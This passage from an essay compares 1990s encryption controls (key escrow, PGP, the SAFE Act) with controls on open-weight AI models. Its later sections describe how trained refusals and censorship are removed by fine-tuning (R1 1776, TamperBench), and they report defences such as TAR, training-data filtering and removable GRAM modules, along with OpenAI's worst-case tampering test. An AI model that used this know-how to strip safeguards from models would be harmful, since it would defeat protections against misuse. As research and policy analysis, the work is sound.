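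Foreign governments made its claim more believable. France supported the American approach, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. Britain backed away after Labour took office in 1997. That year the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in its guidelines, and in October the European Commission rejected it outright. Without foreign partners, an American company that adopted escrow would be selling products the American government could unlock to customers whose own governments didn't want escrow.

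The administration still controlled exports, and in October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption, up from 40 bits, for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later products. The extra 16 bits made a key about 65,000 times harder to find by trial and error. Licences would last six months, so that a company that made no progress could lose its permission. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than fifty members.

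It is unclear how many of the alliance's members meant to deliver. Bidzos, whose company belonged to it, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later said that some members had wanted to help and others just didn't want to say no. According to McConnell, the general feeling in government by late 1997 was that strong encryption had already spread beyond its control and there was little point in holding American companies back.

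### The bills that would have made access compulsory

In 1997 Congress came closer to banning encryption without police access than the administration's assurances about a voluntary system might suggest. It did so through a bill meant to do the opposite, Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have protected Americans' right to use and sell any encryption and relaxed the export rules. Several House committees had the power to amend the bill, and their versions contradicted one another.

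The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* kept Goodlatte's title but reversed much of the content. After January 31, 2000, anyone who sold an encryption product without a means of immediate access for the authorities would face up to five years in prison. The bill would also ban making such products for distribution, distributing them, or importing them for use in the United States. The ban included programs given away at no charge, for which the remedy was a court injunction rather than prison. People could keep using products they had before the deadline.

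People could therefore have legally kept the copies of PGP already on their computers, but giving a copy to a friend would have been illegal. An earlier proposal, the Anti-Electronic Racketeering Act of 1995, would have restricted free software differently, by treating posting a program on the Internet as sending it abroad. In practice, this would have outlawed most online distribution of strong encryption, even between Americans.

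The decisive committee vote, on September 24, 1997, was on an FBI-backed amendment to SAFE by Representatives Michael Oxley and Thomas Manton. It would have required access to encrypted data within the United States. Civil-liberties groups urged members to reject it and similar proposals (EPIC, *An Open Letter to Members of the House Commerce Committee*, 1997). Baker, by then a lawyer in private practice, also wrote to the committee with objections, and he reports in *Letter to Commerce Committee on Oxley/Manton* (1997) that a member used his letter in the debate. The committee rejected the amendment 35 to 16, according to a message from that evening forwarded by Joffe (*FBI Encryption bill defeated*, 1997).

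The House Committee on Commerce then approved its own version of the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) by 44 to 6. Under the bill, no law could force people to hand over control of their keys in advance, though existing search powers would remain. The bill also created a centre to help police with decryption. The committee had concluded that the export rules hurt American manufacturers without giving the police what they needed. But it left the question of compulsion slightly open by ordering a study of how mandatory key recovery would affect commerce, privacy and law enforcement.

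Neither side could get its bill through. Compulsory escrow could not win a majority in a committee that mattered. Its opponents' bill, SAFE, stalled for the time being. Gerald Solomon, who chaired the committee that controls access to the House floor, had warned that SAFE would not get there without key-recovery language, according to a trade-press report that McCullagh (1997) passed on in *Congress to compromise away crypto-rights, from ComDaily*. SAFE's supporters also lacked the votes to override a promised presidential veto.

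### How the export rules gave way

The government's deal with industry collapsed before its two years were up. In September 1998 the administration allowed freer export of 56-bit encryption, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes as a retreat from the earlier key-recovery requirements. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption and saw no reason to accept less, since stronger encryption cost no more to build or run.

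In 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the House floor. On September 16 Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Under the regulations issued on January 14, 2000, key length no longer mattered much, and companies could export most mass-market products after a single review. Diffie and Landau interpret the timing as a tactical surrender in which the administration gave industry most of what it wanted but kept the power to change the rules again, which a statute would have taken away. They also note that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

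On this account, Congress played a larger role than it does in Jarvis and Martin's interviews. The industry's argument may well have decided the outcome, but a bill approaching the House floor gave the administration a reason to accept it in September 1999 rather than some years later.

### The best case for free software

Free software may still have mattered at an earlier step. Once PGP was available abroad and on home computers, a voluntary escrow scheme could not reach anyone who preferred PGP. To reach those people, the government would have had to ban the alternatives, which required the agreement of Congress, and Congress did not agree. On this view, the programmers left the government needing to make ordinary software illegal, which it was much less likely to achieve than persuading people to buy a particular telephone.

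The agencies understood that a voluntary scheme had this weakness. In February 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department told the National Security Council that technical solutions would work only if they were in "all" encryption products, which would require legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group, obtained the briefing through a freedom-of-information request, and EPIC (1995) compares it with one of the administration's public assurances of May 1994 that escrow would stay voluntary. The contrast does not prove that anyone was lying, because the White House may not have taken the agencies' advice.

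This argument didn't depend on PGP, however. Any commercial product without escrow created the same gap, and the device that prompted Clipper was made by AT&T. PGP was different because the government had nobody to bargain with. AT&T recalled its first encrypting telephone when officials asked, and fifty companies joined an alliance to protect their export prospects. The government had no comparable offer to make to the thousands of people who already had PGP.

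Diffie and Landau make a similar point about exports. The rules treated software as a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, and they broke down when programs came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries. If an operating system left the United States with its encryption removed, foreign programmers could add their own, which was much easier when they had the source code. The regulations of January 2000 support this explanation. Someone posting free source code online generally had only to notify the government, which suggests that officials had come to see licensing such postings as impractical.

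They give free software only part of the credit and give more prominence to the growth of the Internet. They also say the military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good encryption instead of paying for its own. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules, although Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key encryption, had been arguing about this subject long before he worked there.

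### What most people used

Although PGP had been free for nine years by 2000, Diffie and Landau wrote that year that encryption still protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications. Export rules were much of the reason, even though they banned no programs within the United States. Large American companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want the expense of maintaining two versions, so they often gave Americans the weaker, exportable one.

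Free software could do little about weak encryption in mobile phones, because callers could not install PGP on them and most did not know which cipher their phones used. Karn testified that American manufacturers had chosen weak ciphers for their new digital phones to satisfy the export rules, and that researchers had just shown how to break one of them in minutes or hours on an ordinary workstation. He blamed mainly the export rules, but also industry politics and public apathy.

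At the same hearing, a Justice Department official made the related argument that serious users would not trust encryption from untested sources on the Internet. Karn replied that people already got PGP, SSH and Netscape's web browser that way, and that public source code let outsiders find mistakes. He was right about technically minded users. But Netscape was a company that wanted to export its product and had to consider the legal risks, so its popularity does not show that programs beyond the government's reach were becoming the normal choice.

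The NSA apparently worried most about companies like that. Baker said the agency would gladly have let Zimmermann and the criminals write all the encryption software they liked if no company with more than $10 million in annual sales wrote any.

Industry's resistance seems to have been a more important cause of key escrow's failure than free software. If Microsoft and the telephone makers had accepted key recovery, most people would have ended up with escrowed encryption without thinking about it, and only those willing to take some trouble would have used PGP. Escrow would probably still have failed without PGP if the companies had fought just as hard, because they could have pointed to well over a hundred foreign products. Free software did make the voluntary scheme easy to avoid, and it gave the lobbyists a good example.

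### When pre-emptive release defeats a control

The encryption case suggests seven conditions that favour a programmer who releases a tool to defeat a control. Each is a matter of degree, and encryption did not fully meet all of them.

1. The free version is a full substitute for the controlled one. PGP could protect an e-mail at least as well as an escrowed product. Nautilus came less close, because callers had to take turns speaking, and neither program could replace the weak cipher in a mobile phone.

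2. Copying is cheap. Someone who gave a friend PGP on a floppy disk still had PGP, so the program could spread faster than lawyers could write letters about it. AT&T's first encrypting telephone was a physical box, so a recall was enough to take it off the market.

3. Others can remake it. If every copy of PGP had vanished, programmers could have written another from published methods. The textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the code for several strong ciphers and sold about 30,800 copies in its first edition, and an Italian site offered the same code for download. Ylonen's SSH showed that one capable person outside the United States was enough.

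4. Ordinary users can run it. Encryption met half of this condition. PGP worked on a home computer, but it demanded more patience and understanding than most people had, and this did more than any law to limit its use.

5. It stays useful for years. A program with a weak cipher goes out of date as computers get faster: in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. PGP's keys were far longer, and a better program released later would not make messages encrypted with the old one any easier to read. That is why the Intelligence Committee's exemption for existing products would have mattered so much.

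6. Publishing it is lawful, or the government cannot effectively punish it. Americans could legally give encryption to other Americans, and Ylonen was outside American jurisdiction. The export investigation probably made other programmers more careful, but it could not bring PGP back. A ban on distribution like the one proposed in 1997 would have made the next release riskier for anyone in the United States.

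7. The control is worth little unless it covers almost everyone. The agencies' 1993 briefing took this view of escrow. It was correct about careful criminals, but many others went on using ordinary telephones although they knew the police could tap them.

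## What happens to a model's controls once its weights are published

An open-weight model can fully replace a controlled one only if its controls are not part of the download or can be removed without damaging the rest of the model. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals at low cost, but adding knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is much harder.

### DeepSeek R1 and China's content rules

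China provides a case of people removing a state-required control after a model's release. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI deal largely with content and apply to open and closed models alike, as Özcan and colleagues point out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two layers of political control: DeepSeek trained the model itself under state-required constraints, and it added server-side filters to its official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics.

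Filters like these don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 10,030 politically sensitive questions to a downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese model, and counted 13 clear refusals. The same model was much stricter on its official website. Anyone who downloaded QwQ avoided most of its political controls without altering the model.

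Downloading R1 was not enough to escape its controls, because DeepSeek had put much of the control in the weights. Naseh and colleagues built their set of questions from ones that a downloaded R1 would not answer properly, after discarding any that American models treated as unsafe. R1 flatly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it declared that Taiwan had been Chinese since ancient times.

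The law seems to have shaped these answers. *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025), by the research group China Media Project, describes R1 apparently withholding a disputed death toll because of a legal rule against "inaccurate or unsubstantiated" information. It is less clear that the law required DeepSeek to build the restrictions into weights it was releasing worldwide, when it could have limited them to its own app.

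In February 2025 the American AI company Perplexity published the weights of R1 1776, a version of R1 altered to remove its censorship, for others to download. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company's staff identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model further on factual answers. Perplexity's model description, *R1 1776*, reports tests on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and reasoning scores on a par with the original. If that is right, users could replace R1 with R1 1776 and lose only the control.

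### How much Perplexity removed

The refusals disappeared, at least in English. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions and got no refusals or stock statements.

The accuracy of Perplexity's R1 1776 was more doubtful. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to a sample of 600 questions with answers they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models acted as judges and rated the original more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. R1 1776 had, for instance, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The researchers weren't neutral, since they were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method of getting answers from R1, and AI judges also make mistakes. Even so, users had some reason to be careful with R1 1776's answers about Chinese dissidents.

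The Chinese government's point of view also proved hard to remove. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (March 2025) reports that R1 1776 handled most contentious Chinese topics with more nuance in English but had hardly changed in Chinese. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and said that the government had done an excellent job on human rights in Xinjiang. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (June 2025) describes the same problem in other "uncensored" versions of R1, which no longer withheld answers but repeated state claims about Taiwan.

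Compression may explain some of this. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it needs less memory. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 with and without compression. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision copy did not refuse. Perplexity's own service had been running a compressed version until a fix in April 2025, so the China Media Project may well have tested a compressed version in March. The retraining had apparently left traces of the old behaviour in the weights, and compression was enough to bring it back.

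Whether the control failed depends on what it was for. Someone who wanted to ask about Tiananmen in English could get an answer from R1 1776. If the aim was to keep the official account in front of people who weren't looking for another, the control lasted better, partly because some companies didn't retrain the model. Nvidia, the chipmaker, offered R1 to businesses with no sign that it had adapted the model, and its policy left such changes to the developers using it. But a control on help with biological weapons is aimed mainly at the few people who will look for a way around it.

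### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, has the developer play the attacker during training. In simplified form, it takes the weights *w*, makes a copy, and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, which gives new weights *A*(*w*). It then adjusts the original *w* to make this sum as small as possible:

*H*(*A*(*w*)) + λ · *G*(*w*)

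*H* measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, *G* measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and λ sets the balance between them. The difficulty lies in *A*, because a real attacker can use attacks the developer didn't practise against and can keep attacking for longer.

Researchers who develop such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where one step is one adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found in their review of the field that even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

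*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger independent test, subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defences, to nine kinds of tampering. It scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because careless tampering can make a model comply with every request but lose most of its knowledge.

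Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Fine-tuning on harmless material also raised the scores, though by less, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, a real but modest improvement, but it also made the model perform so much worse that few people would choose to use it, even if it were safer. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test, against roughly 45% for the same model without the defence. Eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

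Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None held up against full-strength attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did better when the researchers allowed only a short attack with very little harmful data. One defence then cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such defences may therefore stop a brief attempt, but attackers choose how long to keep trying. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. Preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, gave no sign that size helps.

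### Knowledge the model never learned

R1 had learned about Tiananmen before DeepSeek trained it not to discuss the subject, so the information was still there for others to recover. A developer can avoid this by leaving the information out in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to see how well this works for biology that might help someone make a weapon. (Casper and O'Brien also led the review of tampering research, and Casper worked on *TamperBench*, so these findings come from a fairly small circle of people.)

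The researchers trained the models on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list and kept the documents with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small AI classifier could then read the rest and decide which to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, roughly 8% to 9% of the total.

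It turned out to be hard to test whether a model lacked knowledge of biology. The usual test asks multiple-choice questions with four answers, and a model that knows no biology can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

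The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given the best existing defences after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

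O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can manage that can train for longer. The researchers think good text would be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the collection was deliberately fairly harmless. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help. This is a guess, because nobody has worked out how good the attacker's collection would have to be. Those requirements would probably deter an amateur, but not a government laboratory.

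Partial filtering seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. This isn't surprising, since a fact that appears in many documents will still be in the data after half of them are removed.

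Mixing misleading biology into the later training didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues found that it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents exposed the models to enough of the subject for them to guess well.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A company could train one model with virology data and another without, but frontier models are too expensive to train twice. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has looked for a way to get both models from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM.

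GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. On ordinary text, the shared weights *w* learn in the usual way. On virology text, the model uses *w* and the virology module *m* together to make its prediction, but in the simplest case only the module learns from the error *L*:

*m* becomes *m* − η · ∂*L*/∂*m*, while *w* stays as it was.

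As a result, most of what the model learns about virology ends up in *m*, which the developer can delete afterwards. The researchers sometimes let *w* learn from the virology text too, and they control how cleanly the knowledge separates by choosing how often to do this. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 different models.

The most realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and was about as resistant to malicious fine-tuning. The same kind of fine-tuning almost completely reversed the effect of an "unlearning" technique, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

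GRAM may work better than filtering when the labels are poor, as they usually are in huge collections of text. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, filtering let the unlabelled virology through. With GRAM, the virology module still learned much of it, so deleting the module removed more than filtering did.

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. After deleting the module from each, they measured how far through its training an unrestricted model had been when it predicted virology text equally well. By that measure, deletion worked better in larger models. But the larger models without the module still knew more virology than the smaller ones without it. This makes the improvement with size less reassuring for a government, which would mainly care how much a model knows.

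This approach is attractive for open weights because a developer could publish the model without its virology module and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The developer would have to delete the module from the published file, because anyone could edit the file to turn a disabled module back on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, but mentioned this research as a possible way to make them safer.

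GRAM is a long way from practical use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used it in any product and may never do so. The experiments measured how well models predicted the next token, which is only loosely related to how much help they could give in a laboratory. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so mixed up with ordinary science that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate the two.

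### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that wants to know how dangerous its open-weight model could become has to remove the safeguards itself before anyone else does. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on difficult science questions did not suffer. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking contests.

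OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others, and it trailed o3 in cybersecurity. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about level with o3 on average and three to five points above an updated R1 with a browser.

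OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the altered model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models the same hostile training, so the true difference was probably even smaller.

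The comparison with rivals is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it would make a poor permanent rule. If every new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last one published, the small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it did bring in SecureBio. The test measured what attackers could do in 2025, and people can now connect the same weights to better tools and train them on better data.

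Even so, this is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses dangerous requests. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts.

### Requiring that a capability be absent

An open-weight developer could easily obey a law that required models to refuse help with biological weapons, but the law would do little to stop a determined user. Hossain and colleagues found no model whose refusals survived. A law could instead require that models lack the capability at release. A developer would then have to show that its model could not give dangerous help even after a specified amount of hostile training. A test like OpenAI's could measure this.

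Filtering might work for virology, but not for everything that a government might want to control. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with other researchers' experiments, in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to help with dangerous science, while insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request needs no special knowledge. A shutdown switch doesn't depend on what a model knows, so filtering can't replace it.

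Users can also supply the missing knowledge later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, they answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document can read it without an AI model. That is a fair point when the user needs one fact, but it is weaker when a model can search through hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and explain how they fit together.

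Because a model can learn from documents, a company that hosts one can leave dangerous biology out of it and give trusted laboratories a database that contains the missing material. The publisher of an open-weight model can't tell a vaccine researcher from anyone else, so leaving the material out takes the built-in knowledge away from the researcher too.

A regulator would have trouble checking what went into a model's training, because the large AI companies keep their training data secret, partly for competitive and copyright reasons. Asked about filtering dangerous material out of that data, *Deep Ignorance* researcher Stella Biderman said of these companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." The regulator could test the finished model instead, but even if it withstands one attack, somebody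 may find a better one after the weights are public.

The largest model in the filtering and GRAM experiments had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues had not tried to make their model competitive even with others of its size. A model as capable as Kimi K3 might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knows, and these small experiments cannot rule that out.

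## The cost of copying, remaking and running a frontier model

In 1991 anyone with a PC could copy PGP and run it, and a good programmer could have written a replacement. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is nearly as easy to copy, but running it takes a cluster of expensive chips, and training another model like it would probably cost tens of millions of dollars or more. K3 will also go out of date much faster than a good cipher.

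### How Kimi K3 is built

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each step uses only a small part of the network. It has 93 layers, and all but one of them contain 896 smaller networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and picks 16. If *x* is the set of numbers entering this part of a layer, the result is roughly

*y* = *S*(*x*) + Σ *g*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*)

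The sum runs over the 16 chosen experts *E*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ is the importance the router gives each one, and *S* stands for two shared experts that always run.

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 1.8%. Some other parts of the network run every time, so each token uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or 3.7%. This takes about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic of an ordinary model the same size. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need a different 16 experts, so the computer has to have all 896 ready.

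K3 also uses less memory for attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Normally the computer keeps a record of every earlier token, which grows with the text. In 69 of K3's layers, it instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The other 24 layers keep a fuller record. The fixed-size summaries make K3 cheaper to run on very long documents, up to about a million tokens.

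### Copying

At four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide by a company that rents out AI chips, gives the published file's measured size as 1,560,936,091,448 bytes (1.56 terabytes), or about 4.5 bits per weight. Part of the difference comes from the storage format, which adds a shared scale factor to each block of weights.

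The table gives the size of the weights at different precisions. The last column is the number of Nvidia H100s needed just to hold them. The H100 is a widely used AI chip with about 85 billion bytes of usable memory.

| Bits per weight | Size | Download at 1 gigabit per second | H100s to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.9 TB | 1.9 hours | 11 |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 17 |
| About 4.5 (published file) | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 19 |
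| 16 | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 66 |

PGP fitted on a floppy disk, which at the time usually held 1.44 megabytes. K3 would fill about a million of those disks, but connection speeds have increased by almost the same factor. At 2,400 bits per second, a common modem speed in 1991, a full floppy's worth of data took about 80 minutes to download. K3 takes less than four hours on a fast home connection, or about a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. In a data centre, Hyperstack downloaded four complete copies at once, one for each machine in its cluster, in about 32 minutes.

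On the day Moonshot published the model's weights, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Others have made altered copies, such as the more heavily compressed *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*.

People on both sides of the open-weights debate accept that nobody can recall a published model. Amodei gave this as a reason for concern in Anthropic's July statement. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, replies in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that a company could only ever cut off its own customers. That is true, but those customers can include criminals, and cutting them off does more good when they have no equally capable model to turn to.

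K3's licence gives Moonshot some control over businesses. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Nothing in the model file enforces this. Like the "US only" label on PGP, the condition is followed by people who choose to respect it, but it also influences companies large enough to be worth suing.

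The file's size makes it a nuisance to host. The makers of the 2.5-bit copy ask for donations towards storage and say the main bottleneck is space on Hugging Face, the site where most people get open models. By contrast, hobbyists could host PGP on thousands of bulletin boards at almost no cost. If Hugging Face stopped hosting frontier models, one would be harder for casual users to find, but a determined user would need only one other source.

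### Training another one

Moonshot has published much about how it made K3, including a 47-page technical report and some of its training software. It described how it collected the training data but did not release them, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. This is normal for open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable ones and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has released its model's weights, data and training code, so companies could publish all of it too.

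Someone with the data and the skill would still have to pay for the computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts the arithmetic in a training run into dollars like this:

cost = *F* / (*s* × *u* × 3600) × *p*

*F* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *s* is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and *p* is the hourly price of a chip. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose it achieves 30% of that and costs $2 an hour, the price Hyperstack paid per chip in its K3 test.

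Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $11 million. OpenAI's GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost about $120 million to train, and xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, more than $900 million. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for those two models speculative. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so training K3's 104 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount, would cost about $35 million.

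These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. They may also leave out much of the later training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to codepointer, Moonshot used 51 million small virtual computers for K3's practice. A newcomer would probably spend closer to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues estimate it takes to develop a leading system, whereas Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP.

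Nobody has to retrain K3 while copies of it exist, so the cost of training matters mainly for its successors. PGP 1.0 had a bad cipher, and volunteers helped replace it within 15 months. Volunteers can fine-tune K3 too, but training a frontier model costs far more than writing a program like Nautilus, which Rubin said wasn't rocket science. If the few companies that can afford that training stopped publishing weights, hobbyists couldn't produce the next frontier model.

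Improving existing weights costs less than starting again. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model is K3 with extensive further training and some changes to its attention layers, according to the Chinese news story *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). On a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, K3 was 0.9 percentage points better than the average model and K3.1 Pro was 5.1 points better than average. Moonshot used its own chips and engineers, so this is only weak evidence of what outsiders could do.

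A given level of ability also gets much cheaper to reproduce over time. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. If the estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 took roughly an eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5. A group that cannot afford to match this year's best model might therefore be able to afford an equivalent next year.

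### Learning from a stronger model's answers

One way to make a model cheaply is distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers by minimising

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*t*ₖ | question, *t*₁ … *t*ₖ₋₁)

Here *t*ₖ is the *k*th token of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gave that token after seeing the question and the answer so far. The error *L* falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write, and the developer can train the student this way without the teacher's weights.

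This saves computing because the teacher's answers are much better training examples than ordinary web pages. If the teacher has worked through a difficult programming problem, the student can learn from the solution without making thousands of failed attempts. The student must already be a capable model, though, and it learns only from the kinds of questions the developer asked the teacher.

In a letter to senior members of the Senate Banking Committee on June 10, 2026, Anthropic accused operators connected to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude. Gupta's *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter* reports 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 44 days, from April 22 to June 5. That is about 650,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account each day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic said the aim was to bring Qwen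 closer to its own Mythos Preview model in software engineering, reasoning and cybersecurity.

If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the operators would have collected about 58 billion tokens, around a tenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their small models from scratch. At $15 per million tokens, Moonshot's price for K3's output, the answers would have cost less than $1 million. Claude's output may have been several times more expensive, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

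The figures come from a competitor's accusation, and they don't show how much Qwen improved. Amodei himself argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. That seems plausible, because a model trained mainly to imitate another needs someone else to build the better model first.

Distillation makes open-weight models partly dependent on hosted ones, whose owners can try to close the accounts used for it. PGP never depended on the Clipper chip in this way. But K3 can also be used as a teacher, and a developer with a private copy doesn't need an account that someone else could close. The developer can also see the probability K3 gives to every possible next token, which gives a student model more information than the finished text does. Publishing a strong model therefore makes it cheaper for others to produce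 smaller ones.

### Running

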